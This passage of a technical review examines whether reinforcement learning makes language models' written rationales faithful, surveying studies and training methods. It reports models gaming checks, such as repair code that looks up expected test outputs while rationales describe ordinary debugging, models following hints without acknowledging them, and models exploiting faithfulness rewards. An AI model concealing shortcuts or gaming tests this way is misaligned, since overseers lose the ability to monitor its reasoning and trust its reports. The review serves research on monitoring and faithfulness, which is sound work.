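Both versions of the reply therefore protect soundness better than faithfulness. Extra questions work against the subtraction rule because it gives wrong answers. They do nothing against a model that divides correctly without writing any steps and then writes an unrelated rationale, because its answers are all correct. Hard tasks tie the answer to the text only while the model needs the text, and it may stop needing it as training makes it better at the task.

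### Causal importance and sufficiency before and after training

Yu and colleagues measured this with CIR, which tests how much the answer depends on the rationale, and SR, which tests whether another model can recover the answer from it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises, choosing tasks the model could already do some of the time. Each run used GRPO on 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

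CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17, so training did not reliably improve either measure. Tasks that started with low scores rarely reached high ones. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting those rationales short made almost no difference to the answer.

On small sudokus, the trained model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules, then gave an answer without writing out any deductions. On matrix problems, it listed the operations but didn't carry them out. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B ended up with "reasoning process here" as its entire rationale, a placeholder it had copied from the prompt's explanation of the format.

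Rationales became vague even though the reward doesn't directly favor vagueness over detail. One possible reason is that an error in a concrete step can lead to a wrong answer, while a vague plan is harmless. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. But this cut-off doesn't apply generally, since on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. With Qwen2.5-7B, SR generally improved, but neither measure correlated significantly with accuracy.

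Higher scores don't guarantee sound steps either. One of the longer rationales from the model trained on MATH is about the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square standing on one corner, but the rationale describes a triangle with two corners outside the region. The triangle's area happens to be 4.5, the right answer.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the tasks needed rationales. They trained a second copy of the model on each task, with the same settings but a prompt to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the copies without rationales were about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the models with rationales were 18 points more accurate.

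They conclude that a model can learn many of these tasks without using its rationale, so rewarding the answer does little to shape the text. The comparison supports this well because it doesn't rely on cutting or editing rationales. A low CIR on its own could have other causes, such as long stretches of checking. But if the written steps had been essential, a model that couldn't write any should have been less accurate, and it was less accurate on the tasks with high scores but not on those with low scores.

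The comparison shows that a model could learn the task without a rationale. Because the two models were trained separately, it doesn't show that the model that wrote a rationale didn't use it.

Mendi and Bent trained a model for accuracy alone on deciding when an assistant should speak, and its results on their faithfulness tests stayed close to the original model's. Repeated runs with the same reward differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did, so a small change in a single run is weak evidence that the reward caused it.

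### Hint tests during training

Planted hints instead test whether a reader can tell from the rationale what influenced the answer. Xiong and colleagues call this monitorability. Earlier studies had reported that monitorability improves early in reinforcement learning even when it isn't rewarded, and Xiong and colleagues wanted to know how general this effect was.

They started with Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, so both already wrote long rationales. They trained each for 800 steps, rewarding only accuracy and format. The table shows their 0-to-1 score from the previous section, averaged over both models and several kinds of test question.

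| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and results then plateaued or declined slightly. The figures somewhat exaggerate this contrast because the early gain is calculated using the best result in the first 300 steps. A lucky measurement there makes the early gain look larger and the later one smaller.

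The effect also depended on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and much more on programming. Instruction-following data, on which a model earns reward for meeting explicit requirements in a request, gave the most consistent gains. Adding 600 steps of it after 600 steps on the other subjects raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model, although this also made the training longer.

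The correlation between accuracy and monitorability was positive for some combinations of model and subject and negative for others, so better answers did not reliably come with more informative rationales. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* likewise found that standard reinforcement learning can increase the reward while the model's rationales leave out the shortcuts it uses.

Xiong and colleagues looked for changes inside the models that might explain the gains. Versions whose outputs varied less usually scored higher, perhaps because they had settled on a few patterns of reasoning that were easy to read. The researchers also measured attention, which is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Versions with higher scores gave more attention to the prompt, both while writing the rationale and while answering, but often gave less attention to the rationale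 while answering.

Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt may be more likely to mention the hint without relying any more on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

Another of their tests counts against the claim that reliance on the rationale did not increase. They changed the conclusion at the end of a rationale and checked whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, the versions that did well on hints also tended to follow the changed conclusion, though the link was weaker and less consistent for the smaller model. Attention weights are also only a rough guide to what influences an answer, so the claim is plausible but not settled.

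### Models that read images

A model that reads images can get its answer from the picture without relying on its written rationale, which makes it easier to see when the rationale and the answer disagree. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on questions about counting and spatial relations. Another model judged whether each rationale's conclusion matched the answer that followed.

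As training continued, accuracy rose but agreement between the rationale and the answer generally fell, even on questions with no misleading text. Training on examples with misleading captions made the model more accurate when captions were wrong but did not stop the fall in agreement. The size of these effects is uncertain because results varied widely between random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but they point out that their definition is weaker than the usual one. A model can easily write a justification for an answer it already has, so agreement is only weak evidence that the rationale reflects how the model chose. Disagreement is much stronger evidence of a problem, because a rationale that argues for one option probably doesn't explain accurately why the model chose another.

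They also tested five models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. Replacing the usual rationale with an empty one changed accuracy by less than 2.3 percentage points in 23 of 25 comparisons and raised it by more than 5 points in the other two. When the rationale began with a false claim, the models that stayed most accurate were also the ones whose answers most often contradicted their rationales. These models apparently used the picture to answer without correcting the false claim in the rationale.

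OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and two of Google's Gemini models were more consistent, so contradictions of this kind are not inevitable. But the companies have not published enough about their training to show why these models were more consistent.

Li and colleagues directly measured how much models rely on their written rationales when rating picture quality. They gave each model a rationale it had written about a different picture. If the model relies on the rationale, its ratings should follow the other picture's quality. The table gives rank correlations between the models' ratings and people's ratings.

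| Model | Own rationale | Swapped rationale, actual picture | Swapped rationale, other picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, reward for close ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 7B, reward for correct ranking | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 32B before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, reward for close ratings | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, both models followed the text, even though it described the wrong picture. Afterwards, the 7B models mostly followed the picture, while the 32B model still followed the text more.

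The rationales had nevertheless become more useful. When the original 7B model used rationales from the model trained for close ratings, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained 7B model did almost as well with the original model's rationales (0.88) as with its own (0.89). At 32B, using the original model's rationales lowered the trained model's result from 0.82 to 0.66. Training had improved both the rationales and the model's direct use of the picture, and at 7B the better use of the picture made the better rationales nearly unnecessary.

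### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different properties.

| Study | Starting model | Property tested | Change after training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Sound steps | Rose on hard maths |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Reliance on the rationale, and whether it gives the answer | Each fell on nearly half the tasks |
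| Mendi and Bent | Qwen3-8B | Reliance, compared with filler | Little change |
| Xiong and colleagues | Two small reasoning models | Whether the rationale reveals a hint | Rose early, then mostly levelled off |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Agreement between rationale and answer | Fell |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B | Reliance on a swapped rationale | Fell, more at 7B |

Rewarding correct answers has the best record on soundness, as expected from the reply. Unsound steps sometimes lead to wrong answers, so the reward discourages them somewhat, but it has no such effect on a rationale that the model doesn't need to reach its answer.

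Some of the apparent fall in reliance may also be an improvement, since a model that corrects planted mistakes looks less dependent on its rationale. In Jia and Mu's tests, a model trained on R1's outputs followed planted mistakes to a wrong answer in only 3% to 17% of cases, depending on the question set, which they attribute partly to self-checking. It is also sensible for a model to ignore a description of the wrong picture. The comparison with models trained to answer directly avoids this problem because it involves no false text.

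Difficulty seems to have opposite effects in two of the studies. Jia and Mu found more reliance on written steps in harder tasks, while Xiong and colleagues found that rationales revealed hints less often on harder questions. Both findings can be true, because a model has to work through the steps of a hard question unless a hint lets it skip them. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models often take the answer from the hint without saying so.

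The difficulty of the training problems also affected monitorability. The smaller model averaged 0.21 after training only on maths problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts, compared with 0.39 after training on easier problems. The researchers think the hard problems produced too few successes for the model to settle on a clear way of reasoning.

Some starting models have more good reasoning to reinforce than others. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, rationales that were already clear and useful tended to stay that way, while vague ones rarely improved. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended with low scores on most tasks. The starting models in the table have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

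A large gain in accuracy can come from a model learning to work through problems in its written rationale or learning to solve them without relying on it. Both earn the same reward, though only the first makes the rationale more important to the answer. A developer can find out which is more likely for a given task by also training a copy of the model to answer directly. If the copy does just as well, the reward did little to encourage the other model to rely on its rationale.

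## Rewarding the rationale as well as the answer

Developers can directly train a model to rely on its written steps. Some methods show the model a few good rationales before reinforcement learning starts. Others score the rationale along with the answer, or change what the model learns from each score. Several of these methods have made models rely more on their rationales with little or no loss of accuracy, but other attempts have had no measurable effect or made the model worse.

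### Imitating a few rationales first

Vague rationales rarely improved under task reward alone, perhaps because the model wrote too few clear ones to reinforce. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation on eight puzzles, including small sudokus and matrix problems. Causal importance (CIR) and sufficiency (SR) had been close to zero on these puzzles after training with task reward alone.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model than Qwen2.5-3B, was prompted to solve examples as if it were teaching a student. Qwen2.5-3B then imitated the reasoning but not the answers, so that it would learn a method rather than the solutions. Finally, it was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

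| Rationales imitated | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without imitation and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. These sets are tiny compared with the 20,000 examples per task used in reinforcement learning.

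These results suggest that training doesn't require a strict choice between imitation and reward. Imitation gave the model a way of reasoning that it would seldom have tried on its own, and CIR and SR then kept rising when only the answers earned reward. DeepSeek also began R1's training with a short supervised stage, though mainly to make the text readable. But the experiment provides little evidence in favour of human explanations, because a model wrote every rationale. Human explanations might work less well, given how much wording affected what models learned in earlier experiments.

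### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

Without a stronger model to imitate, a developer can put the measures themselves into the reward. Yu and colleagues tried two versions:

- R = task reward + α · SR
- R = task reward + β · CIR

The researchers calculated CIR at ten points in each rationale to save time. For SR, they called the verifier during training and cut attempts per question from eight to four.

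Each reward raised its own measure and generally the other one too. Final accuracy was about the same as with task reward alone. In three further runs with the CIR reward, the model learned more slowly at first but ended at a similar accuracy. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the SR runs because the verifier calls were too expensive.

A model could raise its SR score by copying the question into its rationale. But the stricter SR−, which guards against this, also rose, so copying can't explain the whole gain.

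A model can also raise CIR by padding its rationale and leaving everything useful to the end. In the earlier example, the model that needed its rationale had a CIR of 0.21. With padding, the probability of $4 would stay at 0.1 until the last of the four cuts, and CIR would rise to 0.28 (three times 0.368, divided by four). Since checking lowers CIR, the reward could favour padding over checking. The rise in SR suggests that padding wasn't the main effect, since it wouldn't help a verifier recover the answer. Another model also rated the rationales as having more concrete steps and calculations, although their wording was less varied than after imitation.

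Adding the scores together has a drawback that the pen question makes visible. The table uses α = 1, the weight that worked best.

| Rationale | Answer | Task reward | SR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Find the number of lots and multiply by the price | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A clear rationale with a wrong answer earns as much as a vague one with the right answer, and the subtraction that happens to give the right answer earns as much as the correct division. Giving the bonus only for right answers would fix the first problem but not the second. Neither measure helps the model find a solution. On tasks where the model almost never succeeded at first, the extra rewards did not reliably improve accuracy.

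### Rationales that other models can finish

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, start from the idea that if a rationale really leads to its answer, other models should be able to pick it up partway and arrive at the same place. Their method, REMUL, works like this:

1. The model in training, called the speaker, writes a rationale and an answer.
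2. A program makes three shortened versions, keeping the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines.
3. Three listener models from different developers each continue from each version and give an answer.
4. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine answers that match its own.

The points don't depend on whether the answer is right. If the speaker and all the listeners make the same mistake, the speaker still gets full marks. Training on this reward alone made Qwen3-14B more open about hints and more dependent on its rationales, but less accurate.

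The table gives our averages over the four reasoning tests in the paper. "Hints mentioned" is the share of answer changes caused by a hint that the model attributes to the hint. The last two columns show how much accuracy falls when the rationale is cut short or contains an inserted mistake. Higher scores suggest that the model relies more on the rationale.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Hints mentioned | Cut short | Inserted mistake |
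|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Reward for listeners' agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |

Training on the sum of the two rewards worked poorly. The agreement reward rose slowly and the correctness reward hardly moved. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict. The weights may also have contributed, because the paper's formulas give up to nine points for agreement and only three for a correct answer.

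They solved this by training for the two goals separately. After reinforcement learning on agreement, they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on the reference answers. The loss covered only the answer's tokens, so it did not directly push the rationale towards any particular wording. The resulting model, shown in the last row of the table, improves on the original in every column, although rewarding correct answers alone still gave accuracy one point higher.

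A speaker could easily win agreement by stating its answer in the first few lines. The model would then do well even with most of its rationale missing, and the "cut short" score would fall. The score rose, so this probably did not happen much.

The gains depended on the variety of listeners and the choice of training questions. With three copies of the speaker as listeners, the accuracy gain remained, but the increase in how often the model mentioned hints mostly disappeared. With a single randomly chosen listener, the accuracy gain disappeared too. Training on logic problems like those in one of the tests raised accuracy on that test from 77.3% to 83.0%, but the model then mentioned hints less often than before any training.

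The gains are modest, and some were measured on few questions. One test has only 120 questions, so its 2.6-point improvement in how often the model mentioned hints amounts to at most three answers. The similar gain of 2.8 points on the largest test, which has 3,259 logic puzzles, is better evidence.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* leaves the reward alone. The model writes its attempts and receives its scores in the usual way, and the method intervenes only when training turns those scores into new parameters. The aim is to make it harder to learn a direct route from the question to the answer that bypasses the rationale. The paper compares four ways of doing this:

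- The update mask hides the question from the answer's tokens while training computes the update, so they have to get their information through the rationale.
- The gradient mask leaves the computation as it is but stops training from directly strengthening the links from question to answer.
- CoT Gradient lets only the rationale's tokens contribute directly to the change in parameters.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the question in a direction chosen to increase the loss, which makes a direct route less reliable.

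In one experiment, a small Gemma model learned arithmetic from questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the guess, even when it was wrong, and rarely mentioned it. All four methods made the model mention the guess much more often. With CoT Gradient, the model also answered more questions correctly when the guess was wrong.

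In another experiment, larger Gemma models were trained to repair faulty programs and rewarded for passing tests they could see. They learned to write programs that looked up the expected output for each visible test. Nearly all their programs passed those tests, but only about 32% of hidden tests succeeded. After ordinary training, the rationales described a routine search for bugs. After training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the lookup code often appeared in the rationale as well, though the gradient mask did not have this effect.

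The models kept using the shortcut, so these methods improved disclosure but not behaviour. Disclosure here means that a reader can recognise the cheating code in the rationale, whether or not the model admits to cheating.

The most demanding test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained on maths problems without hints. When wrong hints appeared at test time, the model followed them about equally often after ordinary training and after CoT Gradient. Ordinary training made it less and less likely to acknowledge the hints, but with CoT Gradient, the hinted value appeared in about 90% of the rationales that followed a hint. CoT Gradient did not affect accuracy on problems without hints.

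That 90% may make the method look better than it is. When a model follows a hint, the hinted value is also its answer, so any rationale that states its conclusion will contain that value. How often the model explicitly acknowledges the hint is better evidence, and that rate stayed stable under CoT Gradient but fell under ordinary training.

The two masks scale poorly because the computing resources they need grow with the square of the text's length, which ruled them out for the 7-billion-parameter model. The other two methods, CoT Gradient and FACT, avoid this problem.

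### Giving credit for supported steps

The methods so far aim at reliance or disclosure. *FaithRL* instead uses "faithful" in a sense closer to soundness. It rewards steps that use only the evidence needed to answer the question.

The training questions require facts from several documents. Sometimes a necessary document is missing, and the correct response is to say "I don't know". The reward for an answer depends on how the model performed before training:

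| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, including a justified refusal | + the starting rate of wrong answers |
| Refusal of a question it could have answered | 0 |
| Wrong answer | − the starting rate of correct responses |

On one of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 54.1% of questions correctly and 32.8% incorrectly. At those rates, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.328 and a wrong one receives a penalty of 0.541. If the documents contain the answer, guessing is better than refusing only when the model has at least a 62% chance of being right.

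A verifier then checks each step against the labelled evidence. Training reinforces only the supported steps in outputs that score above their group's average, and discourages only the unsupported steps in outputs that score below it. Suppose a model answers the pen question with "6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 5". Ordinary GRPO makes the whole text less likely, including the correct division, while step-level credit penalizes only the incorrect multiplication.

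The lucky subtraction, "6 − 2 = 4", is harder to catch because it uses only numbers from the question, so it might well pass a check on where the numbers come from. Detecting it also requires checking the inference.

The results below are averages over three sets of questions. The remaining responses in each row are unnecessary refusals.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong |
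|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Qwen was about as accurate as it was with GRPO, but it gave half as many wrong answers. The method combines a new answer reward with step-level credit, and using either one alone lowered accuracy by three to five points compared with GRPO.

The share of supported steps in Qwen's rationales rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Training rewarded almost exactly this quantity, so a large rise is unsurprising. On maths problems from outside the training data, the reported gain was only 6.5 points. The verifier added about 14% to the processor time. The data requirement is a larger burden, because someone has to label the evidence that each question requires.

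### Rewarding usefulness to readers

Researchers tried rewarding several qualities of a rationale at once before reinforcement learning on answers became standard. MARIO (Ramnath et al., 2023) trained small models to give correct answers and to write rationales that were plausible, consistent with the answer and free of repetition. It labelled each sampled rationale with its scores on these qualities, trained the model on the labelled text, and then prompted it with the labels for the highest scores. Human raters preferred the resulting rationales to those from a model trained by imitation alone. But none of these qualities shows that the model used the rationale to reach its answer.

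Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* whether rationales help people answer questions. Neither the model's accuracy nor a rationale's similarity to a reference explanation predicted this well. Their GEN-U score estimates how much a rationale helps a reader answer similar, unseen questions. They used it to train models to write more useful rationales without losing much accuracy.

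More recent work aims for rationales that help readers predict the model's responses rather than solve the problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a 2026 method called counterfactual simulation training, which rewards rationales that help a second model predict how the model that wrote them would respond if the question changed.

The two goals can favour different rationales. Suppose a model actually prices pens by subtracting 2 from the number of pens. The rationale "6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4" would help a reader price nine pens correctly, at $6, while "6 − 2 = 4" would help the reader predict the model's wrong answer, $7. A developer should reward the first kind of rationale to teach pupils and the second to find the model's mistakes.

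### Rewards that did not work

Mendi and Bent tried to make Qwen3-8B rely more on its reasoning when deciding whether an assistant should speak. A correct decision earned 1 point, or 1.3 if cutting the rationale short would have changed the decision. They trained three models with this bonus and three without it, then used the filler control described earlier to measure how much the content of the rationale affected decisions.

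| Model | Effect of content, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 |
| Accuracy reward, three runs | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Accuracy reward with bonus, three runs | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

The runs with the bonus were more consistent, but none of the six beat the original model. The accuracy-only runs varied too much for the gap between the two groups to mean much. The decisions did not measurably improve either.

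The reward itself had no filler control, which Mendi and Bent think explains the failure. A model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content. The bonus must have gone mostly to correct decisions to stay silent, since cutting the reasoning mostly changed silence to speech. The models may also have had too little to learn from, because in about 15 of every 16 groups all the attempts earned the same reward.

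The rationales did look better after training with the bonus. The model gave the correct reason for speaking in 47% of cases, compared with 38% before training. But the two people who classified the stated reasons agreed only 38% of the time, so even this improvement is doubtful, and the model may give the correct reason without acting on it.

Zhao and colleagues found that training image-reading models to answer correctly made the models contradict their own rationales more often. They tried to prevent this by giving credit for a correct answer only if a judge model found that the rationale reached the same conclusion. Used alone, this reward kept rationales and answers in agreement, but the models tended to trust misleading text too much.

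Combining the reward with training examples meant to make the model more robust caused serious problems. In 40% of cases, these examples added a caption or the opening of a rationale, which was equally likely to be right or wrong. The model was supposed to learn to check this text against the picture, but training became unstable and the model learned to copy the text instead.

In one test, the picture showed carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, but the caption called the carrots celery. The model repeated the caption as its entire rationale and answered "celery sticks". A model trained on the same examples without the consistency requirement wrote its own description of the picture and answered correctly.

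The new reward made copying more attractive. Repeating a correct caption produces a right answer and a matching rationale, so it always earns full credit. A model that overcomes a misleading opening can still receive no credit if it gives the right answer without correcting its rationale. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the starting model was not good enough at telling valid reasoning from invalid to find a better strategy.

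Sivakumaran and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure by rewarding Qwen3-14B directly for mentioning hints. The model went from mentioning 65.9% of hints to 78.4%, by far the largest gain in their study. But its accuracy fell by about five points, and it relied less on its rationales in both the cutting and the mistake tests.

These failures have a common cause, often called Goodhart's law. Each reward was based on a sign that normally accompanies a faithful rationale, such as a decision that changes when the text is cut, a conclusion that matches the answer, or a mention of a hint. Training then reinforced whatever produced that sign, and the model could produce it more easily without reasoning faithfully. A good test of faithfulness can therefore become a poor one once a model has been trained on it.

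Punishments have the same problem, since penalising a model for the content of its rationale can make the rationale less informative without changing the model's behaviour.

### Choosing a method and a held-out test

Each of these methods needs a test that played no part in the reward. For example, CIR is a fair test of a model trained for listeners' agreement, but not of one trained for CIR. The developer should also train a comparison model on correct answers alone and repeat both runs several times.

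Training the model to imitate a small set of clear rationales is probably the best place to start when its own are vague. This requires few resources and doesn't introduce a new score for the model to exploit. If the rationales are already clear but omit shortcuts the model used, CoT Gradient is more promising, because it has worked with hints that were absent from training. The evidence for both methods comes from small models, and mostly from one study each.

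| Method | Main cost | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a few dozen clear rationales, then reward correct answers | A stronger model to write them | CIR with filler, and planted hints |
| Add CIR to the reward | About ten extra probability calculations per rationale | The filler control, planted hints, and a check for padding |
| Add SR to the reward | Two verifier calls per rationale | CIR, and readers who check the steps |
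| Reward listeners' agreement, then fine-tune on answers | Nine continuations per rationale, and a second stage of training | Planted hints, inserted mistakes, and accuracy on new subjects |
| CoT Gradient | Changes to the training software, and the shortcuts may remain | New kinds of hint, counting only explicit acknowledgements, and hidden tests for programs |
| Credit for supported steps | Evidence labels for every question, and about 14% more processor time | Readers who check the logic as well as the sources, and CIR |
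| Require the rationale to match the answer | A judge call per rationale, and a risk of copying | Misleading captions, and rationales swapped between questions |
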